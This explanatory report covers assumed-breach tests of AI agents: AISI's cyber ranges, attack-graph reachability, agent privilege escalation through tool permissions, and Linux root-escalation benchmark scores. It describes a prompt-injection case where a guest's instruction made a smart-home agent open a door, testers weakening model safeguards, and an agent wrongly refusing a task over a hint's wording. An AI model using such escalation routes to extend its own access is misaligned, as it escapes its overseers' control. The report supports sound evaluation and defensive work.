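# Testing how far AI agents can extend their access from a given starting point

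## What an assumed-breach test of an AI agent is

An assumed-breach test is a security exercise in which the attacker starts with some access to the target system and tries to gain more. The testers or the system's owner provide the initial access, such as an employee's account and laptop, and the test covers only what follows. Human security testers have worked this way since at least the 2000s. Government institutes and researchers now run the same kind of test on AI agents to find out how far a model could extend its initial access, either on its own or for an attacker.

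### Why testers start inside

A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission. The US standards institute, NIST, described two viewpoints for such tests in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). External testers start from the internet and have to get past the perimeter. Internal testers act as a trusted insider or an intruder who is already past the perimeter. The organisation often gives them an account, normally with an ordinary user's access, though it can have an administrator's.

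The main reason to skip the break-in is that testers have only days or weeks, while attackers can take as long as they like. *Revisiting Phishing Simulations* (Hand, 2022), written on behalf of the security firm SpecterOps, argues that the outcome of this first stage is already known. If 1% of the staff at a company of 1,000 people click on generic phishing messages (emails that trick the reader into opening a file or giving up a password), each campaign gives an attacker about ten chances to get in. Testing this again usually leads to a recommendation for more awareness training, and it takes time from the more useful work of finding out what an intruder could do next and how to limit it.

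An assumed-breach test starts by granting access, whereas European financial regulators allow similar help only as a fallback. Under TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, testers normally try to get in by themselves, and the active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows the firm to give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines a leg-up as help for testers who cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative.

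Something does get lost. Hand admits that to executives the granted access can feel like cheating, or like a dismissal of controls they have paid for, and they have a point: a mail filter that would have stopped the intruder earns no credit. In symbols, for one kind of foothold,

P(attacker reaches goal) = P(attacker gets the foothold) × P(attacker reaches goal, given the foothold).

An assumed-breach test estimates only the last factor. A value of 60% is alarming if the first factor is close to one, as Hand thinks it is for phishing. It is much less alarming for an account that hardly anyone could steal.

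The granted position can also be less useful to the tester than a stolen one would be to an attacker. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024) describes seven starting positions that the security firm TrustedSec offers, from a single compromised office login to a device that an intruder has plugged into the network. For one of them, the firm requires a working employee's machine rather than a spare laptop with a generic account, because attackers learn a great deal from the traces of somebody's daily work.

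### The basic terms, in one office

Suppose a tester receives the account and laptop of a clerk in a company's accounting department, and the goal is to read the payroll database. The account and laptop are the *foothold*, the access the tester has at the start. Each thing the account is allowed to do is a *privilege*, such as reading the clerk's mail or opening the department's shared folder. The account is not allowed to read the payroll database.

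In the shared folder, the tester finds an old set-up file where a technician left the password for a support account. The password is a *credential*, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, including keys and access tokens. The support account has administrator rights on the office laptops, so the tester can now change anything on the clerk's machine. This is *privilege escalation*, gaining privileges beyond those one was given. The tester then uses the same password to log in to the payroll manager's laptop. Moving from one machine to another in this way is *lateral movement*. The manager's laptop has a saved login for the payroll database.

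The sequence from the shared folder to the database is an *attack path*, a series of steps, each possible only because of what the earlier ones provided. None of the weaknesses along the path would be enough on its own to reach the database, and the company could block the path by fixing any one of them.

NIST describes escalation as moving from user to administrator, and then to administrator of a whole domain (a group of accounts and machines under common management). The D3FEND catalogue entry *Privilege Escalation*, from the US non-profit MITRE, also counts gaining access to an account that can use one specific system or perform one specific function. This broader definition is more useful here because the account worth reaching, such as the payroll manager's, may not have any administrator rights.

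### The agent under test

A language model on its own produces text, so in early attempts to use models for penetration testing, a person had to type in the commands the model suggested and copy the results back (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). An agent does not need that person, because the software around the model, its *scaffold*, gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides an attacking agent into five modules: the model, perception, memory, planning and action.

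In a typical test, the scaffold first gives the model its instructions and a description of the tools. The model writes out its next action, usually a command to run on a machine the testers have prepared. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record, which the model reads before choosing what to do next. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, stops, or uses up its *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write in one run.

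*The Last Ones*, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built, is a typical setting for these tests. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with access to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The record of a long run becomes too long for a model to read at once, so the scaffold condensed it during the run.

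A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. If the scaffold's condensing step drops a password that the agent found three hours earlier, the score gets worse even though the model is the same.

### What a test specification contains

The ECB requires a written plan before a human team carries out a test attack on a bank. The plan covers the simulated attacker and its aims, the targets, the expected attack paths and any help the team may get along the way ("leg-ups"), the permitted and forbidden techniques, and a schedule. A specification for testing an agent needs much the same information, but with a token budget instead of a schedule. It can also include repeated runs, because testers can reset a simulated network and start the agent again from the same place, which they cannot do with a live bank.

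| Part | What the testers decide | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The account, machine, network position or tool permissions the agent holds | Which paths exist, and which real intruder the agent resembles |
| Knowledge given | A network map, machine names, hints, or nothing | How much of the work is searching |
| Tools | Command line, security software, internet access | Whether a failure is the model's or comes from a missing tool |
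| Goal | One file, administrator rights, or control of the network | The length of the path, and how easily a program can check success |
| Limits of scope | Machines and techniques that are off limits, stopping points | The safety of the test, and which real attacks drop out of it |
| Defences present | Updates, monitoring, people who respond | Whether the result carries over to guarded networks |
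| Token budget | The ceiling for each run | How far a slow but steady agent gets |
| Number of runs | One, five, ten or more | The chance of seeing a success that happens only sometimes |
| Scoring | All or nothing, or credit for steps | Whether partial progress is visible |

Readers of a headline result can easily overlook the last four rows, which can change the result considerably. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model from Anthropic, provides convenient examples.

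AISI says that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. NIST notes that a team working covertly has to slow down its scans and other actions, which makes covert tests long and expensive. An agent that is not penalised for setting off alerts does not have to slow down in this way. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems to which the attacker already had access.

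AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Its score therefore depends on the limit, and models tested with different limits are hard to compare.

The number of runs matters most for a model that succeeds some of the time. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single run will fail 70% of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives five as the number of runs for this network. All five would fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the result would wrongly suggest that the model could not complete the network.

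The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so its scoring shows how far an agent got even when it doesn't finish. AISI also ran the model on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, and it did not finish. The record of the runs showed that the agent got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. With only a pass-or-fail score, the result would have suggested that the agent was weak at attacking industrial systems.

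### Why AISI moved from puzzles to ranges

Most early tests of AI hacking used capture-the-flag tasks. These are puzzles, popular in human competitions, in which the player attacks a vulnerable server to find a hidden string of text, the flag. They suited AISI, which often has only a short time to examine a model before its release, because a program can mark them by comparing strings. For public puzzles, competitors' times also provide a ready-made human baseline.

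Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained in a talk why the institute was nonetheless shifting its new work to *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. Players publish solutions to the public puzzles, so a model may have read the answers. That worry has some numbers behind it: He and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark, CTFusion, that recorded 71 cases of memorisation and a 29% drop in success after their removal. But Ghanem's main complaints would apply to a brand-new puzzle as well:

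- Nearly all puzzles run on Linux servers, while company networks are full of Windows machines.
- The network is flat. A handful of small machines can all see one another, and one quick scan maps the whole thing.
- There are few false trails, so the agent seldom has to explore, give up on an idea and go back.
- Good monitoring is almost always missing.
- Finding a string is a poor stand-in for an effect such as getting data out of the network.

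Testers could patch these one at a time. AISI instead built mostly from scratch, running many virtual machines on large physical servers so that it could mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network. It also wanted the contents to be connected as they would be in a real company, where a document in one place may reveal how another part is laid out. Such ranges were scarce, and Ghanem thinks this is partly because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks.

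An assumed-breach test differs from a short puzzle in that the agent must chain many steps together. If an agent succeeded at each step 95% of the time and had no second chances, it would complete a 32-step test in only 19% of its runs (0.95³²). A real agent does get second chances, so its result depends heavily on whether it notices that a step has failed and finds another way. A short puzzle gives it little opportunity to show this. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles but completed only three runs in ten on The Last Ones. The figures come from different tasks and budgets, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a review of 81 papers by He and colleagues, which concluded that puzzle-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability.

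Using a range does not fix every shortcoming of a test. In February 2025, Ghanem said that avoiding detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. More than a year later, the ranges in AISI's Mythos Preview evaluation still had no active defenders.

A test could also keep the realistic network and make the agent break in from outside. Its result would then mix two abilities, breaking in and extending access, and if the agent never got past the perimeter, the test would not show what it could have done inside. When a listener asked whether AISI's ranges included tricking users into giving up their credentials, Ghanem replied that they assume initial access because there are many ways to get it, and the institute wants to know whether the agent can then navigate the network and extend its access. This is Hand's argument applied to a different kind of attacker. Ghanem acknowledged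 that the agent also cannot advance by deceiving people inside the network, which a human intruder would certainly consider.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In all these runs, somebody told the model to attack. AISI writes that Mythos Preview was "explicitly directed" to act and was given network access to do so. The result is evidence of capability, meaning what the model can do when a person wants it done. A high score on a range does not show the model's tendency to seek extra access while doing an ordinary job, since a model might be very capable and never try, or try often and fail for lack of skill.

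A test of an agent's tendency to extend its access can use the same network but needs a different goal. The testers give the agent a harmless task, such as repairing a broken report, leave a route to further privileges available, and count how often the agent tries to use it without being told to. Unlike a capability test, which counts only progress, this test also counts failed attempts.

The two kinds of test also require different safeguard settings. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they often add filters that block dangerous exchanges. In a capability test, a model that refuses a task scores zero, just as it would if it lacked the skill. Testers who want to measure skill therefore ask for a version with the refusals weakened and the filters off. Their results are relevant to anyone who expects that an attacker may one day use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards,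 or obtain a similar model that never had any. When testing for tendency, the most important version to test is the one customers will use, with its safeguards in place.

Removing the model's safeguards takes away an obstacle to measuring the attacker, but switching off the defences of the network under attack changes the target. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), which covers tests of Norwegian banks, prohibits switching off defences even as a leg-up, because the results would no longer reflect the organisation's real capability. A specification therefore has to state separately what the testers did about the model's safeguards and about the network's defences.

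## Listing what an account can reach

To judge how far an agent got from its foothold, testers need to know how far it could have got. They can find out by drawing a *permission graph*, a map of which privileges lead to which others, and calculating everything the starting account can eventually reach. Researchers have studied such maps since the 1990s, mostly under the name *attack graphs*. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) described a method that could start from inside a network as well as outside and work out everything that might follow from one successful attack.

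### States, rules and the reachable set

An attacker's *state* is the set of privileges they hold at a given moment. A *rule* is a statement that anyone who holds certain privileges can gain another. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) used rules of this form and treated facts about the network, such as whether one machine can connect to another, in the same way as privileges.

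Let S₀ be the set of privileges in the foothold, and suppose that rule r requires the privileges in the set Aᵣ and yields the privilege bᵣ. One round of the calculation adds the result of every rule whose requirements the attacker already meets:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {bᵣ : Aᵣ ⊆ Sₖ}

The calculation repeats this step until a round adds nothing. The resulting *reachable set* contains everything an attacker could gain from the foothold using the listed rules. The process always ends because the number of privileges is finite and every round except the last adds at least one.

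### A worked example

Take the office from the previous section, with a few changes. The agent starts with the clerk's account and wants to read the payroll data. The other five privileges are the support account, administrator rights on the office laptops, the payroll manager's account, a connection to the payroll network, and the right to restore backups. There are seven rules:

| Rule | Needs | Yields |
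|---|---|---|
| Password file: a shared folder contains the support account's password | Clerk's account | Support account |
| Laptop support: support staff administer the office laptops | Support account | Laptop rights |
| Saved login: the manager's laptop stores the manager's login | Laptop rights | Manager's account |
| Remote support: support staff may connect to the payroll network | Support account | Payroll connection |
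| Payroll laptop: the manager's laptop has a link to the payroll network | Laptop rights | Payroll connection |
| Payroll login: the database accepts the manager's login, but only from the payroll network | Manager's account and payroll connection | Payroll data |
| Backup copy: the backups include the payroll data | Backup rights | Payroll data |

The calculation takes five rounds:

1. The clerk's account yields the support account.
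2. The support account yields the laptop rights and the payroll connection.
3. The laptop rights yield the manager's account. (They also yield the payroll connection, which the agent already has.)
4. The manager's account and the payroll connection together yield the payroll data.
5. No rule adds anything, so the calculation stops.

The reachable set contains six of the seven privileges. It lacks the backup rights because no rule yields them, so the backup copy is never used.

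To list the attack paths, look for sets of rules that lead to the goal and contain no unnecessary step. There are two:

- password file, laptop support, saved login, remote support, payroll login
- password file, laptop support, saved login, payroll laptop, payroll login

The two paths differ only in how the agent gets onto the payroll network. If it uses remote support, it can do so before, between or after the two laptop steps, which gives three sequences. If it uses the payroll laptop instead, there are two. An agent that reported all five sequences would have found only two paths.

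Suppose the company stops support staff from connecting to the payroll network. In the new calculation, the agent still gets its payroll connection, one round later and through the manager's laptop, and the reachable set does not change. Removing one of the two paths makes the payroll data no safer from an agent that can find the other.

If the company deletes the saved login instead, the calculation stops after reaching the clerk's account, the support account, the laptop rights and the payroll connection. The agent can reach the payroll network but has no login the database will accept. Removing the password file, laptop support or the payroll login would also protect the data, since both paths depend on all three.

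Finding the smallest set of fixes is much harder on a large graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proved that this problem is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every list. No known fast method always solves it exactly. The paper offers a greedy algorithm, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and guarantees a limit on how much larger its set can be than the smallest one.

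### Why reachability is cheap and listing every path is not

The calculation above adds privileges to the set and never removes them. This assumes that no action by the attacker takes away the ability to perform another, which Ammann and colleagues call *monotonicity*. The order of steps then doesn't affect what the attacker can reach, and the attacker never has to undo a step. With n privileges, there are at most n rounds, and each round checks every rule once. Even if each check looks through all n privileges, the total work grows only with n² times the number of rules.

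Without monotonicity, a program may have to consider every combination of privileges separately. Seven privileges have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and each further privilege doubles the number. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) used this more detailed approach, in which each point on the graph describes the state of the entire network. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a research report by Longstaff and Wing (2004), describes an example with 229 yes-or-no facts, whose graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. Building the graph took two hours, mostly because of an inefficient part of the software that the researchers were still improving. Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 points for the same example, one per fact.

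Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, applied the less computationally demanding approach to much larger networks. They produced graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 machines, all able to connect to one another, on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. Their graphs give each rule its own point, linked to everything the rule requires. A single arrow from the manager's account to the payroll data would leave out the payroll connection, which the rule also requires. To gain a privilege, an attacker must meet every requirement of at least one rule that grants it.

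A small graph can contain an enormous number of paths. For example, in a row of 20 machines, two separate weaknesses might lead from each machine to the next, and two more from the last machine to the goal. There are only 40 rules, and the reachable set takes moments to compute. But the attacker has two choices at each of 20 stages, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. Ou and colleagues ran into this problem when an earlier version of their software tried to list every path through a real network of 20 machines.

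Ammann and colleagues argue that it is usually reasonable to assume that attackers never lose anything. In one of their examples, an attack needs a free port (a numbered channel for network connections) on an intermediate machine, and using the port to reach one target makes it unavailable for another. This breaks the assumption, but the attacker can usually switch back and forth between the two targets, so a model that ignores the loss still gives the right answer. Their laboratory had spent more than a year writing down attacks from training courses for penetration testers and had found none that fitted the assumption less well than this one.

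*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* disagrees, arguing that models of this kind cannot represent some real situations. For example, if a single-use login code can open either of two systems, the calculation puts both in the reachable set, although the attacker can enter only one.

A more important exception, which Ammann and colleagues explicitly leave out, is that an agent loses its privileges if a defender notices it and closes the account. The assumption suits AISI's ranges, which had no active defenders, better than a guarded company network. Sheyner and colleagues' detailed graphs can record whether an alarm has gone off. In an example that Longstaff and Wing include, an intruder had a 20% chance of reaching the goal unnoticed, and adding a second sensor between two internal machines cut this to 2.5%. The researchers had chosen the detection rates arbitrarily, so these percentages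 only illustrate the method.

### What a map of a real network leaves out

BloodHound draws permission graphs of company networks. It first covered Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition* describes it as useful both to attackers, who can look for attack paths to use, and to defenders, who can look for the same paths to close them.

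SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) explains how such a map differs from an ordinary list of permissions. A list might show that a support worker has administrator rights on a laptop. BloodHound's map also shows that those rights lead to other people's accounts, because whoever controls a laptop can often take over the account of anyone using it. SpecterOps says that in some customers' networks, every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users had no reason to use those rights. SpecterOps sells a commercial version of BloodHound, so it has an interest in making the problem look common, but the example shows that checking what people normally do with an account is not enough.

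The reachable set is only as complete as the list of rules used to compute it. When BloodHound came out in 2016, it covered a limited number of relationships. Its makers have since added others, including ones that involve Microsoft's cloud accounts and the services that issue digital certificates. Attack paths through certificate services were possible before BloodHound covered them, but earlier versions missed them.

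A map can't include flaws that nobody has discovered yet. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that some servers running VMware's software gave administrator rights to any group of accounts with a particular name, no matter who had created the group. A map made the month before would probably not have had a rule for this. The flaw is also an example of an unusual combination. Creating a group is a routine task, and looking up administrators by name is merely bad design, but together they let someone who can create a group gain administrator rights on the server.

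A map of official permissions also misses passwords in forgotten files. In the worked example, a map without the password file would show only the clerk's account as reachable. The office would look safe, even though the agent could still get to the payroll data in five steps.

Assuming that attackers never lose a privilege can make the reachable set too large, and missing rules make it too small. An agent can correct some of these errors by testing the map. It can open the old file, check whether the password still works, and add a rule to the map if it does. It can also find that the manager changed her password last week and remove the saved login from it. But failed attempts are weaker evidence than successful ones, because the agent may have made a mistake.

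### Giving an agent a map to plan with

To check whether an old password now gives access to anything, an agent normally has to find it again in the long record of its run. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) argues that this is why agents lose track of long attacks, and proposes storing the map of what each account can reach in a database outside the model.

In this design, called ChainGraph, the agent records each weakness, credential and possible step, along with what the step requires and yields. It can then query the database for a path from the foothold to the goal. Each finding is marked confirmed, rejected or awaiting review, which keeps unproven claims out of the calculation. The system also saves the raw output behind each finding, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, so a person can check the evidence.

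On a simulated company network, one database query returned an eight-step path, giving the model about 98% less text to read than the full record. Dos Santos presents this as an illustration from a single run rather than a benchmark. The paper also claims that with such a graph, combining weaknesses becomes a routine database operation. That seems too strong, because the paper leaves out of its scope how reliably a model can fill in the graph from raw output. In the worked example above, anyone could find the path by hand once they had the seven rules. It was harder to open an ordinary set-up file and recognise that one line was a password that still worked.

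### Scoring a list of paths

Testers can also ask an agent to report every path it can find, which is closer to what a defender wants than a single successful attack. Such a list needs two scores. *Recall* is the share of known paths that the agent found, and *precision* is the share of its claimed paths that work when somebody carries them out:

recall = known paths found / all known paths

precision = claimed paths that work / all claimed paths

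Suppose the testers know the two paths in the worked example, and the agent claims four. The first is the path through remote support, and the second is the same path with two steps swapped. The third goes through the backups and fails because the agent has no way to get the backup rights. The fourth works and is new to the testers. It uses a copy of the payroll data that a developer left on a test server that the support account can open.

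Recall is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because the reordered path should not count twice. Counting it again would give 3 out of 4, or 75%. The discovery on the test server does not count toward recall, although it may be the most useful item on the list. If the testers add it to the known paths and score the list again, recall rises to 2 out of 3.

Neither recall nor precision is much use alone, because an agent could get perfect recall by claiming every conceivable path, or perfect precision by claiming only one path it is sure of. False alarms also take people time to check, which was a problem in AISI's source-code review of a cloud platform.

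Testers cannot list every path on a large graph, so they need to count something else, such as rules or reachable privileges. The path through remote support uses five of the six rules in the two original paths, so an agent that found only this path would score 83% by rules instead of 50% by paths. Counting rules is arguably fairer here, since the two paths are nearly identical. Counting reachable privileges suits a defender who mainly wants to know what is at risk.

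Testers should check each claimed path on a fresh copy of the network, because an earlier attempt may have left behind a changed password or an open connection. If the agent carries out the steps itself, it may make an error halfway through a correct path, and the score will partly measure its ability to complete long sequences, as The Last Ones does. Having a script or a human tester carry out the steps avoids this.

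### When the starting privileges are an agent's own tools

An office assistant built on a language model may have permission to read documents, send messages and edit a calendar. These permissions are its foothold, and it can combine them as an intruder combines accounts. Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and points out that harm from agents can come from a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. For example, an assistant that can read a confidential document and message the whole team can share the document's contents with them. On a permission graph, this is a rule with two requirements, like the payroll login.

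A formal definition comes from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Let q be the user's request, and let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T_q

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents. They are distinguished partly by their content, so sending a lunch menu and sending a salary list are different actions. Escalation has a broader meaning here than usual, because an agent can escalate by using a privilege it already has for something the user did not need.

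For example, suppose a manager asks her assistant to summarise a staff survey for her and send the lunch menu to the team. T_q contains two actions, reading the survey and sending the menu. If the assistant also sends the survey comments to the team, that message is outside T_q and counts as escalation. A monitor that checked only tool names would not detect this, because the task required both tools.

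But suppose the assistant also looks at the team calendar to see who will be at lunch. This also counts as escalation, although it is harmless and perhaps helpful, because the definition covers everything unnecessary. There may also be more than one smallest set. If the menu is in both an email and a shared folder, the assistant needs to read only one of them, and the definition does not specify which.

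The definition can also miss a real problem, because a set has no order. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to remove a guest from a shared page and then post a draft there. If the assistant posts the draft first, the guest can read it until they are removed. Both actions belong to T_q, so the definition counts no escalation, even though the guest got access that the manager did not intend. A better definition would compare what each person can reach after every step with what the user meant them to reach.

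Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance. This is a serious problem for a company supervising a working assistant, but a smaller one in a test, because the testers write the tasks and can decide beforehand which actions each one needs.

Outsiders can sometimes use an agent's tools without permission. In a smart-home experiment by Ji and colleagues, a guest was allowed to leave messages but not to open the front door, while the owner's assistant could do both. The researchers added a guest's instruction to a harmless request from the owner, and found that a model trained to resist such instructions could still open the door. On a permission graph, this is a path from the right to leave a message to the right to open the door. Chu traces all the documented attacks on agents' tools in the survey to a related weakness, which is that agents trust the text that tools return.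 Chu sorted the papers alone, so another reader might have found exceptions.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent as a defence. It tracks information as it passes between tools and agents, and blocks forbidden routes. It stopped every attack in their own tests. However, they assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an outsider manipulates it. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that seek extra access on their own initiative, which is the behaviour a test of tendency has to measure.

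## Reaching administrator on a single Linux machine

The simplest assumed-breach test uses a single machine. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account and a command line, and tries to become *root*, the administrator account that can read, change or run anything on a Linux system.

The task suits measurement because researchers control the whole machine and can check the outcome automatically. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) turned it into a benchmark that other researchers still use. Every run uses a fresh virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that is secure apart from one planted weakness. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the test, which puts a new random secret for each run in a file that only root can read, so an agent that merely claims to be root cannot produce the secret.

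### Twelve machines

The benchmark has 12 machines, which fall into four groups:

- Three let the ordinary user start certain programs with root's rights.
- Six give away root's password or login key, or make the password easy to guess. The password may be in a text file, for example, or the same as the user's own.
- One lets the user control Docker, software that runs programs in isolated compartments called containers and that has root's rights itself.
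- Two regularly run a task as root that depends on files the user can change.

Happe and colleagues took these weaknesses from training material for human testers, and two professionals judged the selection typical of capture-the-flag puzzles. All 12 are configuration mistakes. The researchers left out flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because existing tools cover them and attacks on them can make a machine unstable. The scores are therefore weak evidence of an agent's skill with software bugs.

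In each round, the scaffold, hackingBuddyGPT, lets the model run a command or try a username and password. The model has 60 rounds and can read about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The final version of the study, which a journal accepted in October 2025, covers two OpenAI models and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, all now several generations old. The table gives the number of machines solved, out of 12.

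| Attacker | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with summaries as memory | 8 | 10 |
| Professional human tester | 9 | 11 |

Of two conventional programs for automatic privilege escalation, one solved one machine and the other solved two. The human row comes from one tester with seven years of experience, who had about five minutes per machine and could use the internet and any tools. On one machine, the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine, so eight machines solved may be a fairer count than nine.

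The best GPT-4-Turbo set-up therefore performed nearly as well as a professional in a hurry. But Happe and colleagues report only one outcome per machine for each set-up, so a single lucky run would raise a set-up's success rate by eight percentage points.

### What the hints did

Each hint pointed to a type of weakness, such as a root password stored somewhere on the machine. With the ordinary memory, hints let GPT-4-Turbo solve four more machines, all involving passwords. Without hints, it had solved the Docker machine and all three machines with misconfigured programs, but none of the password machines. Apparently, it could use a password it found but did not look for one without a hint.

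The scores with hints probably overestimate what an agent could do with a person's help, because the researchers knew the answer when they wrote each hint. A tester working through a checklist would suggest many wrong directions before the right one, and each would use up some of the agent's rounds. Some hints also included more than the type of weakness. For the two machines with scheduled tasks, they included the exact file or folder that the task used.

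Happe and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of hints. They ran a standard scanning tool on each machine and had the model turn the output into three suggestions. These helped much less than the researchers' hints, raising GPT-4-Turbo from four machines to five and GPT-3.5-Turbo from two to three. The scanner listed the usual technical settings, whereas the researchers' hints could direct the model to places it would not otherwise have checked.

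### Memory and context size

In the basic set-up, the model received a record of its past commands and their output, which the scaffold shortened when it grew too long. In the alternative set-up, the model wrote a short summary after every command and received only that summary. Without hints, using summaries raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from four machines to eight.

GPT-4-Turbo also used its summaries to write down ideas for what to try next, so some of its gain may have come from the extra thinking rather than from a tidier memory. Summaries did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama 3 70B did worse with them, which suggests that the benefit depends on how well a model can interpret what it has seen.

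GPT-4-Turbo also solved eight machines when it could read up to 128,000 tokens and had 120 rounds. Both limits were raised at once, but only one of the eight successes came after round 60, so the longer record probably mattered more than the extra rounds. At July 2025 prices, each solved machine cost $11.43, compared with $1.54 when summaries were used to reach the same score. GPT-4-Turbo solved only five machines when it was also given a large extract from a public guide to privilege escalation.

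### Clues noticed but not used

In one run, GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly displayed a file containing root's password, picked out the password, and searched for it in the same file, but never tried to log in with it. In other runs, agents read private login keys but did not use them.

All the models also ran nearly the same command repeatedly, sometimes changing only the order of its options. Llama 3 8B searched for files in 369 of its 720 rounds without hints. Only 30% of its replies were correctly formatted as instructions to the scaffold. The researchers raised this to 62% with a simple correction, but the model still solved nothing, so formatting errors alone did not explain its failure.

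The models also ignored error messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept using a command even though it returned a permission error every time. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded a useful script but gave up on it because the program needed to run it had a slightly different name on that machine.

The scheduled tasks caused a different problem because the agent had to make a change and then wait for the machine to act on it. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo had made the right change by round 21. It tried to exploit the change over the next four rounds, before the machine had acted on it, then spent the remaining 35 rounds investigating other tasks without checking again. The human tester struggled to get the change right, but then set up a file that would show when the task had run.

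### The same machines in 2026

In their July 2026 survey, He and colleagues list this benchmark among 19 for agents that carry out attacks. They also warn that pass-or-fail scores cannot separate real skill from adaptation to a particular benchmark. That concern is reasonable here because the benchmark's 12 machines have been public for years.

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) used the same machines to find out why small models do so badly. With 40 rounds and no hints, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B solved one machine each, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved five. Hints raised GPT-4o's total to eight and Llama's to two, but did not change Qwen's.

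The researchers then added five techniques to the scaffold. The most useful made the model analyse the latest output before choosing its next command. Others had it reason step by step or gave it reference material on known weaknesses. With all five techniques but no hints, each small model solved two machines. With hints as well, each solved eight, as many as GPT-4o with hints. Probst and colleagues think that the small models had lacked the knowledge to act on a hint and that the techniques supplied it.

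Some hints backfired. Llama 3.1 8B found a misconfigured program on one machine but refused to use it because the hint mentioned "bad" programs, which the model took as a warning.

These scores count a machine as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three runs. This rule is lenient because a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each run would get credit with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

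Probst and colleagues conclude that small models struggle mainly with discovering weaknesses and less with exploiting them, but their evidence is mixed. Without hints, no model solved the machines with a password in a settings file, a password in the command history, or a reusable login key, which looks like a failure to search. However, on seven of the 12 machines, the small models came across the weakness and then ignored it or failed to exploit it. The researchers count failing to recognise a weakness as part of discovery, though it seems closer to GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendency to read a password and not use it.

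Stronger models now have little trouble with any of this. Normann and colleagues ran each model ten times on each machine, using the same general instructions throughout and no machine-specific hints. The table shows how often each model became root within 20 rounds.

| Model | Successful runs out of 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 120 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 119 | 99.2% |
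| PrivEsc-LLM 4B (trained for this task) | 112 | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 97 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (before that training) | 49 | 40.8% |

The round limit matters a lot for some models. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 92.5% with 60 rounds. Rounds here also differ from those in the original study because a model can run several commands in each one. In one successful run, PrivEsc-LLM 4B made nine checks in its first round.

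PrivEsc-LLM 4B shows that automatic checking is useful for training as well as testing. Normann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 4B to imitate 2,000 successful runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which raised its score to 79.2%. They then let it practise on generated machines. Apart from small adjustments for speed and formatting, the reward was

R = 2 × (1 if the agent became root, otherwise 0) − 1,

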